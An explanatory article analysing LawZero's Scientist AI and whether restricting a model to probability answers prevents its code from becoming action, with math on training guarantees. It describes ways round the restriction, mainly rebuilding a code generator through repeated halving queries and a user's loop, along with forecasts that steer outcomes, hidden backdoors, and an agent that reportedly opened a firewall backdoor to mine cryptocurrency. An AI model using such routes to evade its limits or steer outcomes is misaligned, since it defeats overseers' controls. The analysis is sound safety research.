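# Does restricting an AI to probability estimates stop its code from becoming action?

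## What a probability-only AI is, and how code becomes action

Scientist AI is a proposed AI that explains data and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. He means it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, often by writing and running computer code. Scientist AI's central component takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, without writing or running code.

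Restricting an AI to probability estimates does not fully solve the problem of dangerous code. A number between 0 and 1 cannot delete a file or send an email by itself, but people connect models to other software, and the number can determine which program that software runs.

### A probability that a statement is true

The central component is called the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The user gets only that number, with no remark about winter weather or offer to look into it further.

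The language models behind chatbots also compute probabilities, but for the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Given the same sentence about Montreal, a language model estimates how likely each token is to come next, perhaps a full stop or "and", not how likely it is to rain. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay or a working program. The Predictor has no step that picks and appends tokens, though Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that one could in principle recover next-token probabilities from its answers.

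Training also differs. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio says companies train today's models in two stages. They first train a network to imitate what people write. They then apply reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make well-rated behaviour more likely. Part of this stage teaches the model to use software tools and complete tasks. LawZero's design for the Predictor leaves out both imitation and trial and error.

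Each query to the Predictor is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement to judge and x is the context to assume. The answer, which Bengio and his co-authors write as Q(y | x), is the estimated probability of y given x. For example, adding a forecast of a warm front to x should change the estimated probability of rain. The statements may be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so a user can put a program into x and ask whether it finishes without an error. But y has to be either true or false, so a request such as "Write me a program" is not a query.

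One answer is better than another if it is closer to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior belief on a fixed set of data. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with even odds on each, and it lands heads three times in a row. A two-headed coin always does that and a fair one does it one time in eight, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9. The chance of heads on the next toss is then a weighted average over both possibilities, 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94. Anyone with the same prior and the same three tosses must arrive at the same figure. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approximate this kind of answer for any query, using a very broad prior and an enormous dataset. The exact calculation is infeasible at that scale, and a trained network only comes close to it.

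They also want the answers to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true. Calibrated answers can still be nearly useless, as when a forecaster gives every football match the home side's long-run winning rate. They can also be wrong in individual cases. When Bengio and his co-authors describe the Predictor as honest, they allow for mistakes caused by thin data, a bad prior or too little computation, but not for answers that depend on the effects those answers will have.

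### Facts, claims and the code around the Predictor

Most written text records what people chose to say, and much of it is wrong. LawZero therefore plans to sort its training data into two kinds of record before training. Factual statements describe how the world is, and a distinct syntax marks them in the data. They include direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed programs. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said or wrote something at a certain time and place, without asserting that it is true. Bengio and his co-authors cite the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data would contain the fact that the society stated this in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from everything else in the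 data.

Under this rule, a script posted to a forum enters the data as a communication act, while its output when somebody ran it can enter as a fact. The Predictor should therefore learn a good deal about what code does, as distinct from what its programmers say it will do. It is hard to judge how well the sorting would work in practice, because Bengio and his co-authors specify what it must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm.

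Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal rewards or selects the model for the effects of its answers. The theorem that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor depends on this condition, among others.

Scientist AI has two parts besides the Predictor. One is the Explainer, which generates statements for the Predictor to assess. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might sketch a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each step is to hold, and those estimates feed into the final number. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe this as a neutral estimator checking a generator. They accept an Explainer that is less trustworthy than the Predictor, since a misleading argument does little harm if something reliable checks it. But Bengio and his co-authors allow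 the system to return the Explainer's statements alongside the number as an explanation. The Predictor is strictly "probability-only", but a product as a whole fits that description only if the developer keeps the Explainer's text internal.

The Scaffold, the developer's own audited code, makes that decision. It calls the Predictor and controls what to release. It can include a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer or blocks an action when its predicted harm is too high. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate how likely releasing that figure is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. This second estimate is 30%, so the user receives the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

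### Three pillars of agency

LawZero's researchers describe the Predictor as non-agentic, using a particular account of agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none. Fornasiere and colleagues give the examples of a scale, which can only display a weight; a chess robot, which can move pieces on a board; and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because its design favours winning over losing. A classifier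 that only fits its observations lacks it, but acquires a little if its designer gives one category double weight.

Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, which LawZero hopes will be considerable. The design limits its affordances, since the Predictor can only output a number and the posterior determines which number is right. The design is also supposed to remove goal-directedness altogether. The 2025 proposal uses the word "eliminates", while the 2026 overview describes "a marked lack". The later wording seems safer because the network only approximates its target.

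According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one should address most of the ways people could lose control of it. They restrict two, affordances and goals, for redundancy. For code, however, this redundancy is weaker than it appears, because a user can restore both. Affordances depend on what someone connects to the model, and a question can include a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that a plain language model whose training gave it no goals still works in a goal-directed way once software writes a goal into its input and acts on the output. The design leaves intelligence in place, which is the one pillar an ordinary user could not supply.

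### How code becomes action

Suppose someone has four hundred holiday photos with names like IMG_0412 and wants the date in each name. A short script can do this, but while it exists only as text, it has no effect on the photos. The names on the disk change when a person types a command to run the script, or when another program passes the text to an interpreter. The result then informs the next step. If the script stops halfway because two photos have the same date, for example, the person or program can use the error message to write a second version that adds a number to each name.

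Those are the three links of the code-execution channel, the route by which a person or program runs code obtained from a model and so affects the world. When a person runs the code, the channel is slow, and the person could read the script first. A coding loop is a user's program that repeatedly queries a model, obtains or selects code, runs it, and feeds the result into the next query, without anyone needing to read the code.

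The photo script can at worst overwrite some pictures, but code that gets run in the same way can do much more harm. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* recounts a case that Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025, in which one of their AI agents opened a connection to an outside address, in effect a backdoor through the company's firewall, and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero attributes this sort of behaviour to implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. In explicit agency, by contrast, an engineer puts a model in a loop that keeps it acting until the task is done. A coding loop is explicit agency, so it can act on a user's request even if the model has no hidden goal.

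A language model by itself supplies only the first link. It writes the script, and other software runs it. The Predictor only assigns probabilities, so the script has to come from somewhere else. Given the photo script and the statement that it will rename every file and overwrite none, the Predictor might return 0.93. The second link, running the script, happens on the user's computer, so limiting the form of a model's answers does not directly affect it. For the third link, Bengio and colleagues make the Predictor stateless, so each answer depends only on the current query. A user's program can still save the error message and paste it into the context of the next query.

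One use Fornasiere and colleagues hope for is asking whether running a given piece of source code would pose a security risk. A Predictor good enough to answer that can probably also estimate which of ten scripts will do what a user wants, because both tasks require much the same knowledge.

### From oracles to the Predictor

The hope that an AI might be safe if it only answers questions is older than Scientist AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argued that the answers themselves are the danger, since most Oracles would have a motive to manipulate their readers. They proposed one Oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody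 will ever read it, and another that can transmit only a small quantity of information. A bare probability resembles the second design, although thousands of answers together can transmit much more. In February 2025 Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors proposed Scientist AI and noted its likeness to these oracles. The paper on the Predictor's honesty, which LawZero announced on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, added formal definitions and the safety theorem. According to that paper, the main difference from the older work is that earlier researchers tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas LawZero wants to train the model so that preferences are unlikely to form.

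They say their guarantee does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agentic systems that someone builds on top of one. They also note that a Scaffold which calls an untrusted agent as well may make the whole system agentic even if the Predictor is not. LawZero says it is now researching such agentic extensions itself. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. For now, anyone judging the design has to rely largely on its specification.

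Whether the Predictor itself steers events is a separate question from whether a system built on it can act, and the theorem applies only to the Predictor. Does the Predictor in any sense choose what code comes out? If not, can a user still get code from it by asking enough questions or by giving it scripts to rank? Can the assembled system then do what a coding agent does? If a developer managed to prevent all of this, would anyone buy the product?

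## What the restriction removes from the model itself

Thousands of different scripts would rename four hundred photos correctly. When a chatbot writes one, a hidden preference in the model could determine which one it writes without the user noticing. The Predictor has no such choice, because it is given an existing script and a statement about it, and only one number is the right answer. LawZero argues that consequence-invariant training leaves the model no reason to change its answers to serve another goal, such as getting a particular script run.

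### One answer, no memory, no reward for effects

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that measures how far a Predictor's answers lie from the Bayesian posterior. J reaches zero only when every answer matches, so the Predictor can't choose among equally good answers according to their effects. Suppose the right probability for "this script overwrites no photos" is 0.60. If a Predictor returned 0.95 so that somebody would run the script, J would penalise the error like any other.

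Contradictory contexts are an exception. If the context contains a program that can only print 4 and a claim that it printed 5, the context has probability zero. The conditional probability is undefined, so no number is more correct than another. A developer would want to refuse such queries.

Statelessness, the lack of any memory between queries, rules out schemes in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as favouring half of a backdoor on Monday and then, because of that choice, the matching half on Thursday. Some coordination is still possible, because a trained network is a fixed function and can bias its answers in the same direction across a million queries without remembering any of them. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness only as a further mitigation.

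The restriction depends mostly on consequence-invariant training, which bans rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The ban covers the objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among its saved versions. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup squad who wants to forecast the tournament accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. A model rewarded for accurate forecasts after deployment would have the same incentive, so LawZero trains on a fixed dataset instead.

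Cutting the model off from the world during training isn't enough. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) points out that a model could also learn to reduce errors it expects to make later, for instance by biasing its answers in ways that lead engineers to give it more computing power. He wants to exclude anticipated interaction as well as actual interaction. Fornasiere and colleagues call the resulting training signal "myopic" because it depends only on how accurate the present answer is given the present data.

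The Predictor can be trained on the record that a certain script deleted a folder in 2024, but not on a signal that its own estimate of 0.9 led a user to run a script and that the user was pleased with the result. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to enter a larger dataset for a separate training run, as ordinary records, but they forbid choosing among saved versions by their results after deployment. A company could easily select for consequences in this way without meaning to, for example by training five Predictors and keeping the one whose customers shipped the most working software.

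The Predictor can still forecast effects. It can answer queries about what would happen if someone ran a script or if the system released a particular number. LawZero calls such a model disinterested, meaning it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Releasing a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Suppose that many coding tools consult the Predictor on whether a new date-handling library will still have maintainers in 2030. If the answer is 0.9, the tools adopt the library, volunteers follow, and it survives about nine times in ten. If the answer is 0.1, the tools avoid it and it usually dies. Either number would be accurate once given. (Whether a script sorts a list correctly is a safer question, since the answer doesn't alter the script.)

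Bengio and colleagues express the requirement for a released value q as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q̃ stands for what the system releases, and "do" means that the system sets that value by intervention. The condition holds when the Predictor's estimate would still be q if the system released q. Several values of q may meet this condition, or none may.

They also describe a toy world in which a token moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The probability that it moves right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster free to choose could therefore announce 3/4 whenever the token was to the left of some target and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. The token would drift to the target and stay near it while the forecaster remained perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not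 prevent steering.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance removes part of this freedom by requiring the answers to stay the same under any shuffling of the future that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping left and right is one such shuffle in the toy world, so any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5, which defeats the attempt to reach +5 from both sides. A pull towards 0 survives because 0 is its own mirror image, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but a half-trained network almost certainly lacks it, so they require it of the training process instead.

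The Scaffold chooses among self-fulfilling answers. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each candidate value, and the Scaffold picks a consistent one using a written rule that auditors can read, such as taking the value with the lowest predicted harm. If no value is consistent, it can take one that comes close. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the prediction that commits the least about the future. The two rules could well give different results for the date library, but in both cases a person has written the preference down. The procedure depends on correctly answering hypothetical questions about the system's own output, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

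### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and moves it toward the posterior, and neither has coherent goals. The network never quite reaches the posterior, so what it might pick up during training matters for any deployed Predictor. The theorem in Bengio and colleagues covers every step of training.

To decide whether a Predictor is dangerous, its designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare the probability of H when the Predictor operates behind its guardrail with the probability of H when the system returns "noprediction" to every query. The comparison uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2.3. The Predictor counts as dangerous if the rise exceeds a limit, A_safe, which the designers choose. Both probabilities come from the posterior, so the comparison would miss a hazard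 that the data give no hint of.

The theorem is then:

Probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All possible Predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss, the value of J. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can have raised the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step. If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous in the worst band, and training raises the fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor never exceeds one in a million.

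The bound holds because no band's dangerous fraction can exceed the product, so the average over all bands can't either. But it is useful only if the two factors are small enough to keep their product below 1. If C_bad were a trillion in this example, the bound would be 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Bengio and colleagues suggest how small R_shell might be by imagining the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 initially healthy users might require the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

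They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The warning matters more than the number because networks generalise, so mistakes on similar queries often share a cause. A Predictor that underrated all slowly accumulating harms might make the 10,000 errors together, and the fraction could then be close to 1 in 100. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does the same calculation for safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

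An appendix to the theorem replaces the independence sum with a more careful estimate. Within a loss band B, the dangerous fraction at training step t is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B].

The last term makes the fraction small. d_B is roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large, and Ψ_B measures how unusual the harmful pattern of errors is. The other terms make the fraction larger. K_B(t) measures how well features visible to training, such as gradients, single out the dangerous Predictors; K_B^μ measures any skew in the random starting point; and N_H(B) counts the error patterns that would cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) and log N_H(B) to grow only with the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, which should be far smaller than d_B. They also note that Ψ_B can become very small if the harmful errors lie in directions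 where J barely changes. A shared misconception that barely reduces accuracy would be an example.

The rarity of dangerous Predictors would offer little protection if training favoured them. In his talk, Bengio compares a dangerous Predictor to a winning strategy in the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200. Go programs still win regularly because their training rewards winning. The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no comparable reward for causing H.

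### Slipping in code

Bengio and colleagues don work through a coding example, so applying this to code takes some inference. The Predictor writes nothing of its own accord, so it could promote code only by misjudging it. For its errors to favour a hidden backdoor in a large program that a team assembles over thousands of queries, it would have to overrate the module that opens a connection and the one that stores the passwords, underrate cleaner alternatives, and give low estimates of harm whenever the Scaffold checked. These errors would have to persist across different wordings and users, while the Predictor stayed accurate enough elsewhere to keep its loss low. The bound is meant to make this kind of coordinated pattern improbable.

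Small errors can do more damage in code than in conversation, though. Writing `<` where `<=` belongs can open a security hole. If a malicious script is already among the candidates, one wrong estimate of 0.97 for the claim "this script sends no data elsewhere" may be enough to get it run. The argument from rarity gives some reassurance about a long campaign of sabotage, because it concerns harms that need many deviations from the posterior, or very large ones. It gives very little reassurance about a single moderately wrong answer that leads to a wiped disk. If that answer results from too little data or computing power, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

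### Premises nobody has proved

Bengio and colleagues offer a structural argument that R_shell is small, but they have not established this for any specific scenario, and nobody can compute either factor directly. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because it concerns random networks that happen to score well, and no one will ever find by chance a random network that answers questions about Python correctly. They propose trying to refute the claim by training many Predictors and having testers search for dangerous ones among those with nearly equal loss. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none would not prove it.

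The exact posterior must also be safe behind its guardrail, which is another assumption. The guardrail checks each release separately, but many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable result. For example, fifty harmless-looking functions can form one harmful program. Developers would have to check the total effect, or assume it is acceptable, for each kind of harm and each deployment.

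A weaker result does not depend on the premise about C_bad and requires only accuracy and an adequate guardrail. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. But this result describes a limit and gives no figure for a network that a company can afford to train.

Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, a formal condition, "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior" and say they may eventually want to relax it. They believe a developer can write an objective that satisfies it by construction, but the exact relation between this condition and the plain ban on consequence signals still needs to be worked out. A customer who sees only probabilities would have to trust the developer or inspect the training code and the record of how the developer chose the released version.

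Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and others posed in 2021. A network's internal computations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Bengio says his approach doesn't fully solve this. With enough data and computing power, users could trust a confident "true" or "false", but the network might still answer "unknown" when it could have deduced the answer. If its internal computations identified a flaw in a login routine but it returned 0.5 for "this routine has a flaw", a cautious developer would still hold the routine back. These missed deductions therefore reduce usefulness more than safety, provided that users treat uncertainty as a reason to stop.

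The Explainer is supposed to narrow the gap by putting hidden causes into sentences, which the Predictor then scores. Anything it never puts into words remains hidden. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser hidden in the network's weights could, in principle, produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the rarity argument to claim that this is unlikely, so their answer on hidden knowledge depends on the theorem's unproved premises.

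Asked at the talk which part might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of unobserved statements might drift. For example, "This code is secure" could come to mean that reviewers would call the code secure. He had arguments against such drift but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's usage with an ordinary language model's. Before the theorem appeared, Dung and Mai had made the more general point that a mathematical guarantee may rely on too narrow a definition of safety and so leave some catastrophes possible.

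### Whether a pure predictor can hide an agent

Some critics on AI-safety forums think the word "non-agentic" describes only how a model's output is labeled. A network that grades chess moves is a classifier. If somebody plays its top-graded move each turn, the result is a chess player, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

Bengio and colleagues answer this kind of worry by separating the component that acts from the Predictor, which must stay honest. People or audited code can act, with explicit goals, while the Predictor only estimates what is true. Defenders of the design also suggest testing whether a model adjusts its outputs to what people will do with them, as an agent pursuing an outcome must. Suppose a user runs only scripts that score above 0.9. An agent trying to get a script run would raise its score from 0.60 to 0.91 once it learned the threshold, while an honest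 predictor would leave it at 0.60.

That seems to be a real difference in the model itself, but the critics are still right about the whole arrangement. The Predictor can estimate White's chances as readily as Black's, so the question determines which side to play for, and a program chooses the moves by always playing the one with the best score.

Another objection is that training for accuracy could favour a network with goals of its own, even if no one rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Predicting a world full of planners may require skill at planning, and general goal-directed reasoning might be an efficient way to predict almost anything. A network with its own goals would answer accurately only as long as doing so served those goals.

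Bengio and colleagues reply that a model can predict an agent's behaviour without being an agent. They add that the bound is the same whether bad answers come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary approximation error, because sustained harm needs a coordinated departure from the posterior in either case. J penalises such departures. They also argue that the harmful patterns are rare among networks with equal loss.

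This partly assumes what the critics dispute. If networks with goals predict better, they may be common among networks with low loss, or training may concentrate on them, and R_shell or C_bad would then be large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerousness might correlate with ordinary features such as capability, coherence or fit to the data. They suggest testing whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state can pick out a stand-in for the dangerous set among networks with matched loss. A strong signal would count against their argument. This central question has not yet been settled empirically. The absence of a reward for steering is a good reason to expect less of it, but doesn't prove that there will be none.

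### Harms outside the guarantee

The theorem concerns only goals that arise inside the Predictor. Besides honest mistakes, Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries, a rigged prior or dataset, and deployments with interacting Predictors. They also exclude prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read. A coding tool that reads strangers' files would face that risk every day.

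The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse either. If someone asks which of ten scripts would encrypt a hospital's files fastest, an honest Predictor without a guardrail would answer accurately. LawZero describes the trained model as "neither sycophant nor schemer", and adds that it isn't a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an act would violate a moral principle, but that estimate gives it no motive to prevent the act.

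The theorem also doesn't show that agents people build on the Predictor are safe, a question Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They say that training the Predictor through interaction and feedback on results would bring back the selection pressure they set out to remove. But a user can build an agent without any retraining, because a coding loop can supply the goal.

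## Recovering code from probability answers

The Predictor can't take a request to write a script, but it can estimate the probability of statements like "The script starts with the word `import`" and "The next word after `import` is `os`". A user who submits enough statements like these can assemble a complete script, even though the model returns only numbers.

### A generator needs only probabilities and a loop

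Chatbots already write in much this way. The sampler, the software that picks each token from the network's vocabulary, is a short separate program with no knowledge of English or Python. It works because of the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

If the sampler draws each token with the probability the network gives it, it produces every possible text with exactly the probability the network's predictions imply. This holds for any source of conditional probabilities, so a loop of this kind can turn other predictors into generators too.

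Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, generated text with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Gzip shrinks predictable files more than unpredictable ones, so the researchers could derive probabilities from compressed file lengths even though gzip doesn't output them. If adding a certain character lengthens the compressed file by three bits, that character gets a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8. The researchers calculated this for every possible next character, drew one according to those probabilities, appended it and repeated the process.

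"Language Modeling Is Compression" tested the method on photographs, giving gzip the first 250 pixels of each row and generating the other 250 step by step. The results were mostly noise. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B, sampled the same way, produced more plausible continuations, but these also got worse along the row as errors accumulated. Repeated sampling was enough to turn both predictors into generators, and the quality of the output depended on the predictor. The Predictor in Scientist AI should predict far better than gzip.

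### Claim 4.9

The Predictor gives probabilities for statements, not tokens. In their paper on the Predictor's honesty, Bengio and colleagues claim that anyone with a Predictor that approximates its training target well can in principle use it to recover the next-token probabilities of a standard language model (Claim 4.9).

The possible completions of a text can be grouped by their next token. For each group, the statement "the text continues with one of these completions" is either true or false, so the Predictor can estimate its probability. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the full set of next-token probabilities.

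For the holiday photos, the context x might be "In May 2024 an experienced programmer posted a working Python script that puts the date into each photo's file name. The script begins with `import`." The statement y might be "The next token is `os`." An unlimited number of scripts would make y true, but y is only a few words long.

The Predictor should be able to answer because of how LawZero prepares its data. Sorting records into facts and communication acts adds information about who wrote what and, Bengio and colleagues argue, removes nothing. A model that fits those records well must have learned what people tend to write after `import`.

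They include the claim to show that training a model on sorted statements gives up no fundamental capability, since critics might suspect that such a model would handle language less well than a chatbot. They later rely on the claim to argue that the Predictor will understand people's questions. They call it an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods meet it.

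LawZero uses this claim as one of its reasons for expecting the Predictor to understand language as well as existing models do. But if the claim is true, the Predictor contains a text generator that lacks only a sampler, which any programmer can write in an afternoon.

The recovered generator also reintroduces imitation, which LawZero designed the training to avoid. The Predictor can estimate what a certain programmer wrote without adopting the programmer's aims, but a user who draws tokens from those estimates gets text that reflects those aims, as the programmer's own would. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the same effect in language models, where sampling from the statistics of human language often produces agentic behaviour because humans are agents. The user also chooses whom to imitate. Adding "the script passed all its tests" to the context should shift the estimates towards code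 that works.

### Halving the vocabulary

Asking about every token separately would be slow, since choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 100,000 answers. A user can work much faster by asking which half of the vocabulary contains the next token, picking a half at random weighted by the estimated probabilities, and repeating the process on that half.

Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens, in alphabetical order: `copy`, `delete`, `rename` and `sort`. The user's program proceeds as follows:

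1. It asks for the probability that the next token is `copy` or `delete`. The Predictor returns 0.2.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.63. A number below 0.2 would have selected the first half, so the program takes the second.
3. It adds "the next token is `rename` or `sort`" to the context and asks for the probability that the token is `rename`. The Predictor returns 0.75.
4. It draws 0.41, which is below 0.75, and appends `rename` to the script.

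The chance of ending on `rename` is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. A Predictor with consistent answers would give the same 0.6 if asked about `rename` directly. This is the chain rule again, with each token selected through a series of two-way choices.

Bengio helped introduce this way of dividing a vocabulary in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model* (Morin and Bengio, 2005), which built a language model around a binary tree of words. Each fork has a probability for going left or right, and a word's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) puts the number of evaluations at about log₂(W) for a vocabulary of W words, instead of W. The tree in those models is part of the network and speeds up training, whereas the procedure for the Predictor puts it in the user's program,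 so the Predictor's developer doesn't have to cooperate.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also points out that the probabilities of all the words in such a tree add up to 1, because the probabilities of the two branches at each fork do. The user's program ensures this by asking about one branch and assigning the remainder to the other. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 even when a poor Predictor gets them wrong.

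With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 17 halvings are enough to identify one token, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A photo-renaming script of 500 tokens, perhaps fifty lines, takes 17 × 500 = 8,500 queries. Assuming queries run one after another and each takes 50 milliseconds, recovering the script takes about seven minutes. Asking about every vocabulary token separately at each position would take 50 million queries and almost 29 days.

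A program could cut the seven minutes to about two by sending questions in parallel. The first four halvings can lead to only 15 different questions (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so the program could send all 15 at once and use the four answers it turns out to need. Grouping the remaining halvings in the same way would reduce the rounds of questions per token from 17 to five, but the script would require about 30,500 queries.

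A user who wants fewer queries, perhaps because the developer charges for them or limits their rate, can divide the vocabulary unevenly. *Distributed Representations* uses a Huffman tree, which gives frequent words short paths. Similarly, right after `import`, the program could query the probability of `os` alone. If that probability is 0.6, one query determines the token six times out of ten.

The user's program stores the script so far and supplies the random numbers, so the Predictor needs no memory and never picks a token. The user still ends up with a script even if all 8,500 answers are honest and training never rewarded consequences. The safety theorem might hold in full without preventing this.

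### How precise the answers must be

Every answer will be slightly wrong, and the errors could add up over 8,500 of them. To find a limit on the total, picture two copies of the user's program that draw the same random numbers. One receives exact probabilities and the other receives slightly wrong ones. If the exact probability at some step is 0.80 and the wrong one is 0.81, the two copies make different choices only when the random number falls between those values, which happens one time in a hundred. The chance that they ever diverge is therefore no greater than the sum of the errors:

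Probability of a different script ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈₅₀₀,

where eₖ is the largest possible error at step k.

Rounding is the easiest error to calculate. An answer rounded to the nearest value with B binary digits is off by at most 2⁻⁽ᴮ⁺¹⁾. With 19 binary digits, the total error over 8,500 answers is at most 8,500 / 2²⁰, or about 0.8%. With 18, it could reach 1.6%. Rounding to 19 binary digits, or roughly six decimal places, therefore changes the probability of any property of the script, such as whether it runs without an error, by less than one percentage point.

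Delétang and colleagues cite a similar result for arithmetic coding, a method of compressing text with a predictive model. Calculating with B bits of precision lengthens the compressed version of an n-symbol text by an amount proportional to n × 2⁻ᴮ, which is negligible at the 32 or 64 bits computers normally use. In both cases, the effect of limited precision grows in proportion to the length of the text and halves with every added bit. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor's answers as having a fixed precision but don't specify its value, so a developer could choose fewer than 19 bits.

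But rounding is very unlikely to be the largest error. No trained network is likely to match its target to within a millionth on every question. If each answer were off by 0.01, the sum would be 85, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1.

Language models don't come close to satisfying such a bound either, yet they routinely write working programs. The bound is strict because any difference from the exact procedure counts as a failure. A script that names a variable `img` instead of `photo` fails, even though it renames the files just as well.

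Coarse answers can also be enough because much code is close to predetermined. After `for photo in photos` in Python, a colon is nearly certain. If the exact probability of the half containing the colon is 0.998 and the Predictor rounds it to 1.00, the program will always choose that half. The user loses only the continuations in the other half, which would have come up twice in a thousand tries and were probably mostly mistakes.

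A program could recover some scripts even from a Predictor that returned only "more likely than not" or "less likely than not." If a token has a probability above one half, so does any group that contains it. A program that repeatedly halves the set of candidate tokens and keeps the likelier half will therefore reach that token in 17 steps. Repeating this search for each token recovers any script in which every token is more probable than all its alternatives combined.

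The method can go wrong when no token has a majority. Suppose `os` has a probability of 45% and eleven other tokens have 5% each. If those eleven are all in the other half, the program picks that half because its total is 55%, and ends on a token with a probability of 5%. A user who notices this can add details to the context, such as "the script imports only `os`", until one continuation is clearly more likely than the others. Bengio and colleagues also count "the posterior probability of y given x is below 0.7" as a statement that the Predictor can judge. If the Predictor can estimate its own target that precisely, a user who receives rounded answers might recover some of the missing digits with questions of that form.

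### What could make it fail

The procedure depends on accurate answers to questions such as whether the next token of a script comes before `m` in the alphabet. Few people have any reason to ask such questions, so a Predictor could answer them badly even if it were excellent on medicine and on finished programs. This seems to be the most serious doubt about the procedure.

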